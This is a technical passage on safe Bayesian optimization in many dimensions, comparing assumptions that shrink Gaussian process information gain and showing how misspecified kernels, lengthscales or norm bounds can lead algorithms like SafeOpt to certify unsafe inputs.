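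Methods may also do well with many inputs because the functions being optimized are simple. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a linear kernel, with a geometric transformation that stops the search from going to the boundary, and matched the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 inputs. These tasks had no safety constraints. For a linear kernel, γ_T grows only like d log T, so success on such tasks is weak evidence that exploration will work when the function can vary as freely as a Matérn kernel allows.

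A cleaner test would change only the lengthscale and keep d and the candidates fixed, using the 1,024 well-separated corners of the twenty-dimensional cube described earlier. With a squared exponential kernel, noise variance 0.01 and 1,000 measurements, γ_T is almost at its ceiling of 2,308 nats for a lengthscale of 0.5, and at most 810 nats for a lengthscale of 4.5. The valid multipliers for B = 1 are 69 and at most 41, respectively. A computer can check all 1,024 candidates in every round, so the grid and the search for the next input are the same in both cases.

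The experimenter would choose functions with the same norm, share of safe candidates and starting margin, and would record the realized information gain in every round. If the safe set then grew more slowly with the short lengthscale, statistical uncertainty would be the cause. Repeating the runs with the multiplier fixed at 3 would separate the two factors in the confidence width, since any remaining difference would come from σ_t(x).

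## Assumptions that restore polynomial rates

A longer lengthscale reduces γ_T because fewer functions fit the model. Other assumptions about the constraint also reduce γ_T by ruling out functions, so the engineer needs fewer measurements to tell the remaining ones apart. A smaller γ_T makes the posterior standard deviation fall faster and allows a smaller multiplier β. However, a grid with m settings per coordinate still has m^d candidates, which can be too many to search.

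The table compares six assumptions with the unrestricted case, for 20 inputs and 1,000 measurements. The second column sets all constants to one. The third gives a proven upper bound on γ_T for noise variance 0.01, using the same monomial split as the earlier tables. The fourth gives the resulting multiplier for B = 1, R = σ and δ = 0.01. The kernel is squared exponential in every row except the linear one, with lengthscale 1 unless the row gives another. The last column counts the grid points needed if the Lipschitz rule has to certify a neighbour from a margin of 0.1, with at least two settings for every relevant coordinate.

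| Assumption | γ_T, constants set to one | Proven bound on γ_T | Valid β | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 138 | 89 | 15 | no grid needed |
| Sum of 20 functions of one input | 954 | 292 | 25 | 3 × 10^9 |
| Sum of 10 functions of two inputs | 3,296 | 433 | 31 | 10^12 |
| Only two inputs matter, and the engineer knows which | 330 | 75 | 14 | 100 |
| Lengthscale √20 for every input | 4 × 10^17 | 810 | 41 | 3 × 10^9 |
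| Lengthscales 1, 2, …, 20 | 4 × 10^17 | 459 | 31 | 4 × 10^7 |
| None of these | 4 × 10^17 | 2,308 (the ceiling) | 69 | 10^20 |

The value 4 × 10^17 is (log T)^21, which is uninformative here because the information gain cannot exceed 2,308 nats for any kernel with k(x,x) = 1. The formula also omits the constants, which contain the whole benefit of longer lengthscales.

A polynomial rate can still require a lot of data. If the engineer could measure anywhere and always chose the most uncertain input, the bounds in the table would guarantee a confidence width of 1.3 for a linear function after 1,000 measurements. For a sum of 20 one-input functions, the guaranteed width would be 4.5, which is too large to be informative. It would fall to 0.8 after 100,000 measurements.

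### Finitely many features

Suppose the constraint is a weighted sum of D known functions with unknown weights:

s(x) = w_1φ_1(x) + … + w_Dφ_D(x).

For a linear constraint the features are the d coordinates and a constant, so D = d + 1. The kernel is Σ φ_j(x)φ_j(x′), and its matrix for any T inputs has at most D nonzero eigenvalues. If k(x,x) ≤ 1, these eigenvalues add up to at most T. Because the logarithm is concave, the information gain is largest when they are all equal, which gives

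γ_T ≤ (D/2) log(1 + T/(Dσ²)).

For a linear function, the remainder in the bound by Janz and colleagues is zero, and the maximum information gain γ_T grows like d log T.

For 20 inputs and 1,000 measurements, moving from a linear to a quadratic function increases the number of features to 231 and raises the bound from 89 to 701 nats. A cubic has 1,771 features, more than there are measurements, so the bound is no better than the ceiling.

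The assumption excludes every function outside the span of the features. For example, a linear constraint has a single flat boundary with safe inputs on one side, so it cannot describe a controller gain that is unsafe both when it is too low and when it is too high.

The linear case needs no grid. The posterior mean is linear in x, and the posterior standard deviation is convex in x because it is a norm of the vector (1, x). The lower confidence bound is therefore concave, so the inputs where it is at least zero form a convex set. A standard solver can search that set directly in hundreds of dimensions.

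The engineer still has to extrapolate from the starting set. Suppose the starting set extends 0.1 to either side of its centre along each coordinate and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. To predict s at distance 1 with a standard error of 0.1, the engineer needs 50 readings at each end, or 100 per coordinate. With 20 inputs, the total is 2,000 readings. This total grows in proportion to d, and it falls if the safe set expands during sampling.

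*Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, by Krause and Ong, multiplies a linear kernel by a squared exponential one. Its example is a walking robot whose performance depends linearly on d_1 features of the environment and in an unknown smooth way on d_2 controller parameters. With this kernel, γ_T is of order d_1(log T)^(d_2+1), so only the number of controller parameters affects the exponent.

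### Sums over small groups of inputs

Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015), in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, assume that the coordinates fall into M known, separate groups of at most q inputs each, and that the function is a sum with one term per group:

s(x) = s_1(x^(1)) + … + s_M(x^(M)).

All d inputs may matter, but inputs in different groups cannot interact. The kernel is then a sum of M kernels, each depending on only one group.

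To bound the information gain for two groups, treat s_1 and s_2 as independent random functions and split what the readings reveal into two steps. First, the readings reveal something about s_1. The unknown s_2 acts as extra noise at this step, so the gain is at most ½ log det(I + K_1/σ²). Second, suppose someone reveals s_1 completely. The engineer can subtract it from the readings, and what remains is a noisy measurement of s_2, which gains ½ log det(I + K_2/σ²). Together,

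½ log det(I + (K_1 + K_2)/σ²) ≤ ½ log det(I + K_1/σ²) + ½ log det(I + K_2/σ²).

Repeating the argument for M groups shows that γ_T is at most the sum of the groups' maximum gains. Krause and Ong's theorem for two kernels has an additional 2 log T term in its upper bound. That term is unnecessary here as long as inputs can repeat, since two different inputs may agree in every coordinate of one group.

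With squared exponential kernels, each group contributes a term of order (log T)^(q+1). Kandasamy and colleagues state the total as d·q^q(log T)^(q+1), which is linear in the number of inputs. They later reported an error in equation 14 of their analysis, but that equation comes after their proof of this bound, and the two-step argument doesn't use it.

With Matérn kernels, applying the exact rate for q inputs to each of the M groups gives a total information gain of about M·T^(q/(2ν+q)). The guarantee that exploration finishes then requires q < 2ν instead of d < 2ν. For ν = 5/2, this condition is met for any number of inputs as long as no group has more than four.

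*High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups* (2018) lets a coordinate belong to several groups, and the two-step argument covers that case without change. The bound grows with the number of groups. An engineer who knows only that inputs interact in pairs can include all 190 pairs of 20 inputs, but the formula with all constants set to one then gives about 63,000, far above the ceiling. Choosing the right pairing instead is difficult, because 20 inputs can form ten pairs in about 655 million ways. Kandasamy and colleagues try a few random groupings and keep the one that fits the data best. That is reasonable for optimization, but a safety guarantee requires the true grouping from the start.

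### An additive safe set

Kandasamy and colleagues also simplify the search by maximizing over each group separately and joining the results, so their algorithm searches only q coordinates at a time. A safe explorer can't do this, because all groups share the same safety margin. For example, if s(x) = 1 − Σ x_i² with 20 inputs, moving any one input from 0 to 1 is safe while the others stay at 0, but moving all of them to 0.3 gives s = −0.8, which is unsafe.

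Additivity still reduces the number of measurements. If s is a sum of one-input functions, then

s(x) = Σ s(x_i e_i) − (d − 1)s(0),

where x_i e_i is the input with coordinate i set to x_i and all others at zero. Readings along the d axes therefore determine the function everywhere. With ten settings for each of 20 inputs, the axes contain 181 points and the full grid contains 10^20. If the engineer measures the centre often enough to know it almost exactly, the noise at a new input is about √20 ≈ 4.5 times that of a single reading. The axis points must themselves be safe, and a real constraint may cut some of the axes short.

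The theorem for SafeCtrlBO, the additive method from the motor experiment, does not use this shortcut. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* gives a number of measurements that is enough to finish expanding the safe set. For one-input terms it is

Π_j ⌈σ_f √d L_j / (l_j ε_σ)⌉,

where σ_f² is the variance of each term, L_j is the length of the reachable safe region along coordinate j, and ε_σ is the target for the posterior standard deviation. With total variance 1, σ_f√d equals 1. If L_j = l_j = 1 and ε_σ = 0.1, every factor is 10, so 20 inputs require 10^20 measurements. The same paper bounds γ_T by a sum over the terms, so the additive kernel improves the optimization stage while the expansion bound remains a product over all coordinates.

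The product arises because the proof of the theorem covers the whole region with measurements and bounds the uncertainty at each input using its distance to a nearby measured input. The proof does not use the fact that an additive model can combine measurements from different axes. The theorem's number of measurements is therefore sufficient, but an additive constraint can need far fewer.

An additive kernel also helps only if the algorithm certifies each input from that input's own lower confidence bound. After accurate measurements on the axes, such an algorithm can certify an off-axis input directly. An algorithm that uses the Lipschitz rule still has to certify inputs from neighbour to neighbour, and for 20 one-input terms it needs the 3 × 10^9 grid points in the table.

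### A few relevant directions

Suppose s(x) = g(Ax), where A is an r × d matrix with orthonormal rows. The function then changes along only r of the d input directions. If the engineer knows A, they can define the kernel on Ax instead of x, and r replaces d in the exponents of both standard rates.

The number of inputs can still affect the constants. Projecting the unit cube onto r directions can give a region of radius up to √d/2. By the earlier result on the size of the region, this multiplies the Matérn bound by up to about d^(νr/(2ν+r)), which is polynomial in d. The factor is 8.5 when ν = 5/2, r = 2 and d = 20. If the relevant directions are two of the original coordinates, the projection is the unit square and the factor disappears.

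If A is known, the benefit extends to the safe set. Only r coordinates need a grid, and a measurement that certifies x as safe also certifies every input with the same Ax, however far it is from x.

*High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Bandits* (Djolonga, Krause and Cevher) treats the case in which A is unknown. By the chain rule, the gradient of s at any input is Aᵀ∇g(Ax), so all gradients lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. The algorithm picks random centres, estimates slopes there from pairs of nearby measurements, and finds the low-rank matrix of gradients that best fits them. It then runs GP-UCB in the estimated subspace. The method requires r to be known, the second derivatives of g to change at a limited rate, and the Hessian of g to have full rank at the origin.

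Without noise, finding the subspace takes on the order of r³d² log²(1/δ) measurements. This is polynomial in d, but with constants set to one it comes to about 68,000 measurements for r = 2, d = 20 and δ = 0.01. The algorithm divides the difference between two readings by the small step between them, which amplifies any noise. Djolonga and colleagues therefore repeat each measurement at least 1/h² times for a step of length h, or at least 100 times for h = 0.1.

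Their algorithm also does not account for safety, because it draws its centres from a sphere that extends across the domain. A safe explorer would have to estimate gradients inside the starting set. Those gradients lie in the right subspace but may not span it. If the constraint depends on one direction inside the starting set and on a second direction only outside it, no measurement in the starting set can reveal the second one.

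Kirschner and colleagues avoid estimating A. When the version of their line method without safety constraints searches K random lines, its error falls as K^(−2/(r−1)), not counting the error from the search on each line. The algorithm doesn't need to know r. They call r the effective dimension, which is different from the soft count of eigenvalues used so far. Halving this part of the error takes twice as many lines for r = 3 and 32 times as many for r = 11, regardless of d. The search adapts to r, but if the model's kernel still depends on all d coordinates, the structure lowers neither γ_T nor the multiplier that uses it.

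### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

An engineer can also restrict the inputs rather than the function. If all inputs lie on a smooth r-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space, a grid with spacing h needs about h^(−r) points instead of h^(−d). For the Matérn kernel, the variance left between grid points is still about h^(2ν), so the earlier balancing argument gives γ_T of order T^(r/(2ν+r)).

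A sphere in d dimensions has a surface of dimension d − 1. *Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimisation Using Known Invariances* (Brown, Cioba and Bogunovic, 2024) derives bounds for this surface, with d − 1 in place of d in the Matérn exponent, which becomes (d−1)/(2ν+d−1). The straight diagonal of the cube, where 1,000 readings gained at most 53 nats in ten dimensions, is the case r = 1. The constant in the bound depends on the size of the surface. A curve that winds through the cube and passes close to every point has dimension 1, but it is so long that restricting readings to it barely helps the engineer.

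This assumption restricts the inputs and adds no condition on s, so the engineer can enforce it by measuring only on the surface. The ordinary kernel stays valid, the realized information gain automatically reflects the smaller dimension, and the algorithm needs candidates only on the surface. However, the best safe input may lie off the surface, and the surface may cross an unsafe region that a path through the full space could avoid.

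### Known symmetries

Some constraints don't change when the engineer rearranges the inputs. If a robot has two identical arms, swapping their controller gains may leave the safety margin the same. Brown and colleagues assume that s(gx) = s(x) for every operation g in a known finite group G, and they build this into the model by averaging the kernel:

k_G(x,x′) = (1/|G|) Σ_g k(gx,x′).

Here |G| is the number of operations in the group, including the one that changes nothing. It is 2 for the two arms and 120 for five interchangeable heaters. A reading at x also serves as a reading at every image gx.

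For kernels whose eigenvalues decay as a power law, such as the Matérn kernel, averaging the kernel over a finite symmetry group G provably reduces the maximum information gain γ_T on the sphere by a factor of |G|, the number of operations in the group, up to logarithmic factors. Averaging keeps only the kernel's independent directions that have the required symmetry, roughly one in |G|. The proof requires a condition on the eigenvalues of the group's operations that every finite group of rotations and reflections satisfies in ten or more dimensions.

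The factor |G| partly reflects a smaller kernel. If the images of x are many lengthscales apart, k_G(x,x) is only about 1/|G|, so a norm bound of B limits |s(x)| to about B/√|G|. Allowing functions as large as before under the same B requires scaling the kernel back up to variance 1, which has the same effect on information gain as dividing the noise variance by |G|. On a surface of dimension r, the Matérn γ_T then falls by a factor of |G|^(2ν/(2ν+r)) instead of |G|. For ν = 5/2, r = 9 and |G| = 120, the reduction is a factor of 5.5 instead of 120.

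The number of measurements needed for a given standard deviation still falls by a factor of |G|, because the engineer can measure one copy of the domain and infer the rest. Brown and colleagues keep B fixed for the averaged kernel and so obtain a larger saving, by a factor of |G|^((2ν+r)/2ν). Their lower bound nearly matches this saving.

A known symmetry reduces the constant in the bound on γ_T but not the exponent of T. If a Matérn function has too many input dimensions for exploration to be guaranteed to finish, knowing a symmetry does not restore the guarantee. The confidence-width multiplier shrinks only because γ_T is smaller.

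The grid needs only one point from each set of images, so it shrinks by a factor of up to |G|. The safe set gains more, because certifying an input as safe also certifies all of its images, including those that lie beyond an unsafe region. An algorithm using the averaged kernel can therefore reach separate safe regions that ordinary SafeOpt cannot.

Brown and colleagues tested the approach only for optimization. In their experiments, building in just part of the symmetry group saved about as many measurements as building in the whole group and took much less computing. They also used the method to design a current drive for a fusion reactor, where it found a high-performing solution while methods without the symmetry failed.

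### Smoothness that grows with the number of inputs

The Matérn exponent d/(2ν+d) depends on the ratio of ν to d. If ν ≥ cd for some constant c, the exponent is at most

d/(2cd + d) = 1/(2c + 1),

however many inputs there are. For c = 1, γ_T grows no faster than T^(1/3). Any c above ½ keeps the exponent below ½, which restores the guarantee that exploration finishes. Vakili and colleagues consider ν growing faster than d but more slowly than d². The exact exponent then goes to zero, while the first published bound comes arbitrarily close to T.

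*Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) finds the same benefit from extra smoothness across a wider range of kernels. 

The assumption requires very smooth functions. With 20 inputs and c = 1, functions in the Matérn space have ν + d/2 = 30 derivatives in the mean-square sense, so they cannot have the kink that appears when a motor reaches its current limit or a foot touches the ground. Adding an input also requires the function to be smoother in all the existing ones.

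The smaller exponent may not help at a realistic budget. The Matérn kernel's spectral density follows a power law only above a frequency of about √(2ν)/l, which rises with ν. Below that frequency, the kernel behaves much like a squared exponential, and the number of waves grows exponentially with d if l is fixed. For c = 1 and T = 1,000, the rate is 10 with constants set to one. But on the 1,024 well-separated corners of the twenty-dimensional cube, with a lengthscale of 0.5, γ_T is nearly at its maximum even for the squared exponential kernel, which is the limit of infinite ν. The multiplier is also at its maximum there, and the grid still has m^d points.

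### Lengthscales that grow like √d

Longer lengthscales directly reduce the constants in the bound on γ_T. Hvarfner and colleagues let the lengthscale grow like √d, so the typical distance between two random inputs stays a fixed number of lengthscales. The earlier monomial count then bounds γ_T by a polynomial in d for a fixed accuracy.

Expanding (x·x′)^n in the squared exponential kernel gives one term for each monomial of degree n. Its coefficient is 1/(l^(2n)α!), where α! is the product of the factorials of the exponents. With l = √d, the coefficient is

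d^(−n)/α!.

Each degree-n term becomes very weak as d grows, but there are about d^n/n! of them, so their total weight does not shrink. With T measurements at evenly spread inputs, the signal variance along a degree-n direction is of order T·d^(−n). The signal can be distinguished from the noise only once T exceeds a constant times σ²d^n.

With d = 20 inputs, 1,000 random measurements and noise variance 0.01, the signal variance is about 380 times the noise variance for a linear direction, 1.6 times for a product of two different coordinates, and 0.007 times for a product of three. For products of two coordinates, the signal variance equals the noise variance at about 630 measurements, or 1.6d². With fewer measurements, the data show mainly linear behaviour.

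This is consistent with the success of the linear kernel in Doumont and colleagues' tests. They allowed 1,000 evaluations, fewer than d² on all six standard tasks, and adding polynomial terms up to degree five made almost no difference.

Good optimization did not require an accurate model everywhere, though. Doumont and colleagues also fitted the models to 400 evenly scattered inputs and tested them on 100 others. The squared exponential model generally predicted better than the linear ones, so the functions were not simply linear. But the models predicted equally well when the training and test inputs both came from an optimization run. One explanation they offer is that optimizers tend to search locally, where a linear approximation is good.

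A safe explorer cannot ignore the terms that the data leave unresolved, because they remain in the posterior standard deviation. For 20 inputs and l = √20, the terms of degree two and above have a combined standard deviation of about 0.06 at a typical input and 0.16 at a corner of the cube. Until the data resolve these terms, a multiplier of 10 gives a confidence width of about 3.2 at a corner. An optimizer can still follow the linear trend there, but a safe explorer cannot certify the corner as safe from the trend alone.

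Long lengthscales exclude functions that depend strongly on one input. A function that goes from +1 to −1 across one edge of the cube has a norm of at least 2.25 when l = 1 and at least 9.0 when l = √20. Assuming long lengthscales therefore suits constraints that depend a little on every input.

Increasing l also reduces the number of grid points needed to certify the safe set, although that number remains exponential in d. The Lipschitz constant B/l falls, so one exact measurement certifies safety over a distance proportional to l, and the grid can be coarser. With B = 1 and a margin of 0.1, three settings per coordinate are enough instead of ten. For 20 inputs, this reduces the grid from 10^20 to about 3 × 10^9 points.

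### Unequal lengthscales

The engineer may know that some inputs matter much less than others. The kernel can then have a separate lengthscale l_i for each coordinate:

k(x,x′) = exp(−Σ (x_i − x_i′)²/2l_i²).

In the monomial split, the Poisson variable now has a mean of at most ¼ Σ 1/l_i². If the lengthscales grow fast enough to keep this sum bounded, the variance left after degree m no longer depends on d. For l_i = i, the mean stays below 0.42 for every d.

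The proof can also discard weak monomials individually instead of keeping every monomial up to some degree. For l_i = i, 1,000 measurements and noise variance 0.01, keeping the 80 strongest monomials bounds γ_T by 459 nats with 20 inputs. Keeping 119 gives a bound of about 910 nats for any number of inputs, and the multiplier never exceeds 44. Adding a thousandth input therefore barely raises the bound, because that input is assumed from the start to have almost no effect.

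Fasshauer, Hickernell and Woźniakowski proved dimension-independent rates of this kind in 2012 for approximating functions in the squared exponential kernel's space. The rate depends on how quickly the influence of successive coordinates declines. They measure error as an average over the inputs, whereas a safety certificate requires a bound at each input.

This also helps with the safe set. The function can change by at most B/l_i per unit along coordinate i, so the grid can be coarser along less important inputs. With B = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the first coordinate needs ten settings, the second five, the third four and the fourth three. Even with two settings for each of the other 16, the grid has about 4 × 10^7 points, few enough for a computer to check. If the engineer can hold the inputs with lengthscales of ten or more constant, only 19,200 points remain.

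## What a wrong assumption does to the safety guarantee

In ordinary optimization, a wrong kernel wastes measurements or leads the algorithm to return a poor input. Bull (2011) proves in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* that a popular optimizer that estimates its kernel parameters from the data may never find the minimum of some smooth functions. In safe exploration, the same mistake can lead the algorithm to certify an unsafe input, and the engineer learns that it is unsafe by trying it.

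### An unsafe corner

Consider two inputs between 0 and 1 and the constraint

s(x) = g(x_1) + g(x_2) − 0.3x_1x_2,

g(u) = 0.695 exp(−u²/2) − 0.322 exp(−(u−1)²/2).

Since g falls from 0.5 at u = 0 to 0.1 at u = 1, s is 1 at the origin and 0.6 at (1,0) and (0,1). At the corner (1,1), the product term lowers s from 0.2 to −0.1, so the corner is unsafe.

Suppose the engineer models s as a sum of two one-input functions, each with a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1 and variance ½. The additive part of s has norm 1.12 under this kernel, so B = 2 looks generous. The engineer takes 100 readings at each of the three safe points, with noise σ = 0.1. If s were additive, the earlier formula would give s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1) − s(0,0), so the model's estimate at the corner is about 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(3/100) = 0.017. The self-normalized multiplier, computed from the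 realized information gain with δ = 0.01, is 7.9. The lower end of the interval is therefore about 0.06, so the algorithm certifies the corner as safe.

A larger multiplier only delays this, because the standard deviation keeps falling as readings accumulate. The axis readings don't reveal the error, because the product term is zero on both axes and the additive model fits every reading there up to noise. Readings at a safe point off the axes, such as (0.5, 0.5), would reveal it. At that point s is 0.075 below its additive part, and once the axis values are known accurately, this gap equals three standard errors after 16 readings.

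More inputs make small interactions more dangerous. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and if each pair contributes −0.01x_ix_j, the function's value when every input equals 1 is 1.9 below the additive prediction.

### Widening the interval

An engineer who knows roughly how wrong the model is can allow for it. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true function lies within ε, at every input, of some function with norm at most B. The interval for that nearby function becomes

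μ_t(x) ± (β_t + ε√t/σ) σ_t(x),

and the interval for the true function needs a further ε on each side.

The misfit acts like an extra error of up to ε in every reading. Unlike noise, these errors may not average out, so the proof has to allow for an error vector of length up to ε√t after t readings.

In the two-input example, ε is 0.075. The combination s(0,0) + s(1,1) − s(1,0) − s(0,1) equals −0.3, while any additive function gives 0, so an additive function must miss at least one of the four values by 0.075 or more. An additive function with norm 1.4 keeps the largest error to 0.075. After 300 readings the extra term is 13, which raises the multiplier from 7.9 to 20.9 and lowers the bound at the corner to −0.24, so the corner stays uncertified. The extra term adds 0.30 on each side, which is exactly the gap between the estimate of 0.20 and the true value of −0.10, so the allowance is not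 excessive here.

The extra term grows with the number of measurements. For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, it adds 1 to the multiplier after 100 measurements, 3.2 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000. So where the standard deviation has stopped falling, measurements taken elsewhere widen the newly computed interval.

Even under the greedy rule on the whole domain, the added error does not vanish, because the extra term is √t times a standard deviation of order √(γ_t/t). Bogunovic and Krause bound it by ε√((2 + 1/σ²)γ_t). After 1,000 measurements, the tighter variance bound from earlier gives an added error of at most 14ε for a linear model of 20 inputs and 28ε for a sum of 20 one-input functions. Even if the rest of the interval had no width, the linear model would have to be accurate to within about 0.007 to certify an input with a margin of 0.1.

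The engineer also has to know ε. Bogunovic and Krause give a second algorithm that does not need it and has nearly the same regret guarantee. Its intervals may be wrong, and it can discard the best input as long as a nearly optimal one remains. A safe explorer cannot tolerate wrong intervals in this way, because they can lead it to evaluate an unsafe input. The final ε cannot be removed either, because a function within ε of the model may differ from it at a single point that is never measured.

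### Moving the dimension from γ_T into B

Lengthscales cause a less visible version of the problem. An engineer can lower γ_T by assuming a longer lengthscale, but the norm of the true function depends on the lengthscale too. Bull writes the squared norm over the whole space as

‖f‖² = ∫ |f̂(ξ)|² / K̂(ξ) dξ,

where f̂ and K̂ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. If K̂_1 belongs to lengthscale 1, the transform for lengthscale l is l^d K̂_1(lξ). For both standard kernels, K̂_1 never rises with frequency. Shortening the lengthscale from l to l′ therefore divides K̂ by at most (l/l′)^d at any frequency, and the norm grows by a factor of at most

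(l/l′)^(d/2).

The kernel's total variance is fixed, so a shorter lengthscale spreads it over higher frequencies in all d directions and leaves less for slow variation. Slowly varying functions therefore have a larger RKHS norm.

A shorter lengthscale is guaranteed to be cautious only if B rises as the lengthscale falls. Shortening the lengthscale also raises γ_T. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) gives the same factor for both kernels and notes that, in a regret bound, a shorter lengthscale lets B rise by this factor "essentially for free". That refers to how the regret bound grows, whereas in safe exploration B enters every confidence interval in full.

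Lengthening can do worse. Take the function exp(−|x|²/2), which has norm 1 under the squared exponential kernel with l = 1. Under lengthscale l′, the integral gives a norm of

(l′√(2 − l′²))^(−d/2),

which is infinite once l′ reaches √2. Restricting the function to a cube does not help, because its values there determine it everywhere.

| Coordinates d | Largest possible factor, l halved | Norm of the example, l′ = 0.5 | Norm of the example, l′ = 1.4 | Norm of the example, l′ ≥ √2 |
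|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.6 | infinite |
| 5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 24 | infinite |
| 10 | 32 | 7.9 | 581 | infinite |
| 20 | 1,024 | 62 | 340,000 | infinite |

The Matérn kernel is less sensitive to a wrong lengthscale. Bull notes that its spaces for different lengthscales contain the same functions, so the norm stays finite. By the same integral, lengthening from l to l′ multiplies the norm by at most (l′/l)^ν in any dimension. If the lengthscale goes from 1 to √20 with ν = 5/2, B may have to rise by a factor of up to about 42. For a function of norm 1, that could add 41 to the multiplier. In the earlier table for the squared exponential kernel, the same change of lengthscale lowered the multiplier by only 28.

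### Why estimated lengthscales come out too long

Most software picks the lengthscale that best explains the data. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) shows how this goes wrong. Random draws from a Gaussian process vary at a similar rate everywhere, so the model generalizes from a few readings in one region to the whole domain. A function with bounded norm need not vary so evenly. The paper's example is almost a straight line with one bump. The readings come mostly from the straight part, so the estimated lengthscale is far too long and the interval of two standard deviations misses the bump. Averaging over many plausible lengthscales does not fix this. If the bump pointed down, it could be an unsafe region.

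Their remedy is to shorten the lengthscale and raise B slowly during the run, so that the model eventually includes the true function. They criticize earlier schedules for ignoring the dimension, which can make the set of allowed functions grow too fast. Optimization only requires the model to become correct at some point, but safe exploration requires valid confidence intervals from the first measurement. Fiedler and colleagues point out that such schemes might try unsafe inputs.

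### How often the violations happen

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of wrong settings on functions of one input. They first drew 100 random functions with norm 10 and generated 10,000 data sets for each function. Each data set had 100 readings from a quarter of the interval. With a multiplier of 2, the confidence band missed the function somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average, but the rate varied greatly between functions.

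They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 rounds per run and the correct kernel and Lipschitz constant. The last row shows LoSBO, their own alternative to SafeOpt.

| Setting (true norm 10) | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
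| Valid formula, B = 10 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The allowed failure probability was 1%. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate was below this limit, but the theorem's guarantee applies to each function, and on the worst function the rate was 13 times the limit. With the safe settings, many runs never started. The share was almost a third when B equaled the exact norm, and it more than doubled when B was doubled.

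The paper also reports violations when the assumed lengthscale was four times too long, in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since the average rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate, but both are far above 1%. Using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions made little difference to performance when the lengthscale was right. None of these tests varied the input dimension, so they do not show how it affects the violation rate.

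### Can anyone know B?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive B from realistic prior knowledge. Some known formulas for the norm use function values at finitely many inputs, but they require exact values and give only lower bounds. Others, like the Fourier integral, show what the norm penalizes but don't provide a way to turn an engineer's knowledge into a number. B can't be tuned by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial. Choosing a huge B as a precaution can stop exploration altogether, and it isn't clear what would count as huge.

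Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, repeat the argument for control engineers. They accept that the true function usually belongs to the kernel's space, but they object to putting a number on its norm.

### Relying on a slope limit instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It assumes a slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the noise. A reading y at x certifies every x′ with

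y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ 0.

If L and E are correct, every certified input is safe with certainty. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose where to measure, so a wrong kernel, B or β can slow exploration but cannot cause a violation. There is no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that in some cases it does not.

Engineers can interpret L more easily than B, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation. In their experiments, they computed it from the true function on a fine grid, but engineers don't have access to the true function.

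A wrong L causes the same failure as a wrong kernel. In the two-input example, the slope along either axis never exceeds 0.473. An engineer who believes that s is additive would conclude that L = 0.67 holds everywhere. A noise-free reading of 1 at the origin then certifies every input within 1.49, including the unsafe corner, which is 1.41 away.

The number of readings needed to cover the input space still grows quickly with dimension. Each reading certifies a ball of radius (y − E)/L as safe, and the rule cannot combine readings from different directions. With a radius of 0.2, covering the unit cube takes at least 8 readings for two inputs, about 590 for five and 3.8 million for ten. L may also grow with dimension, because a function with slope 1 along each of d coordinates can have slope √d along the diagonal.

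A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches these balls directly instead of using a grid. This avoids the computation a grid requires, but the certified balls stay the same size. Fiedler and colleagues tested the variant on functions of two, six and ten inputs.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm bound and try to learn it. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm during the run, assuming only that the function belongs to the kernel's space. It also treats the norm as local, so the algorithm can explore faster where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and uses the estimate in the usual confidence intervals. It reports better safety and performance than existing methods on simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

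*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, states that the guarantees of such estimates hold on average over random functions, so they no longer cover the worst function. In the additive example, the true constraint is not additive, so it lies outside the space and no finite B is valid. Yet without noise, the smallest norm that fits the axis readings never exceeds 1.12, however many readings the engineer takes.

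An engineer can avoid estimation by using a conservative kernel, with a lengthscale believed to be too short, and raising the norm bound B to match. This still requires a valid pair of lengthscale and B to start from, and in ten dimensions halving the lengthscale can require multiplying B by 32. When Fiedler and colleagues made the lengthscale five times too short without adjusting B, both SafeOpt and LoSBO performed clearly worse.

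### Sampling instead of bounding

The scenario approach replaces a formula with many random samples. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* applies it only to the noise. In one test, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the input. The standard intervals, set for much smaller noise, led to safety violations, while the scenario version stayed safe. It still requires a known norm and the ability to sample from the true noise distribution.

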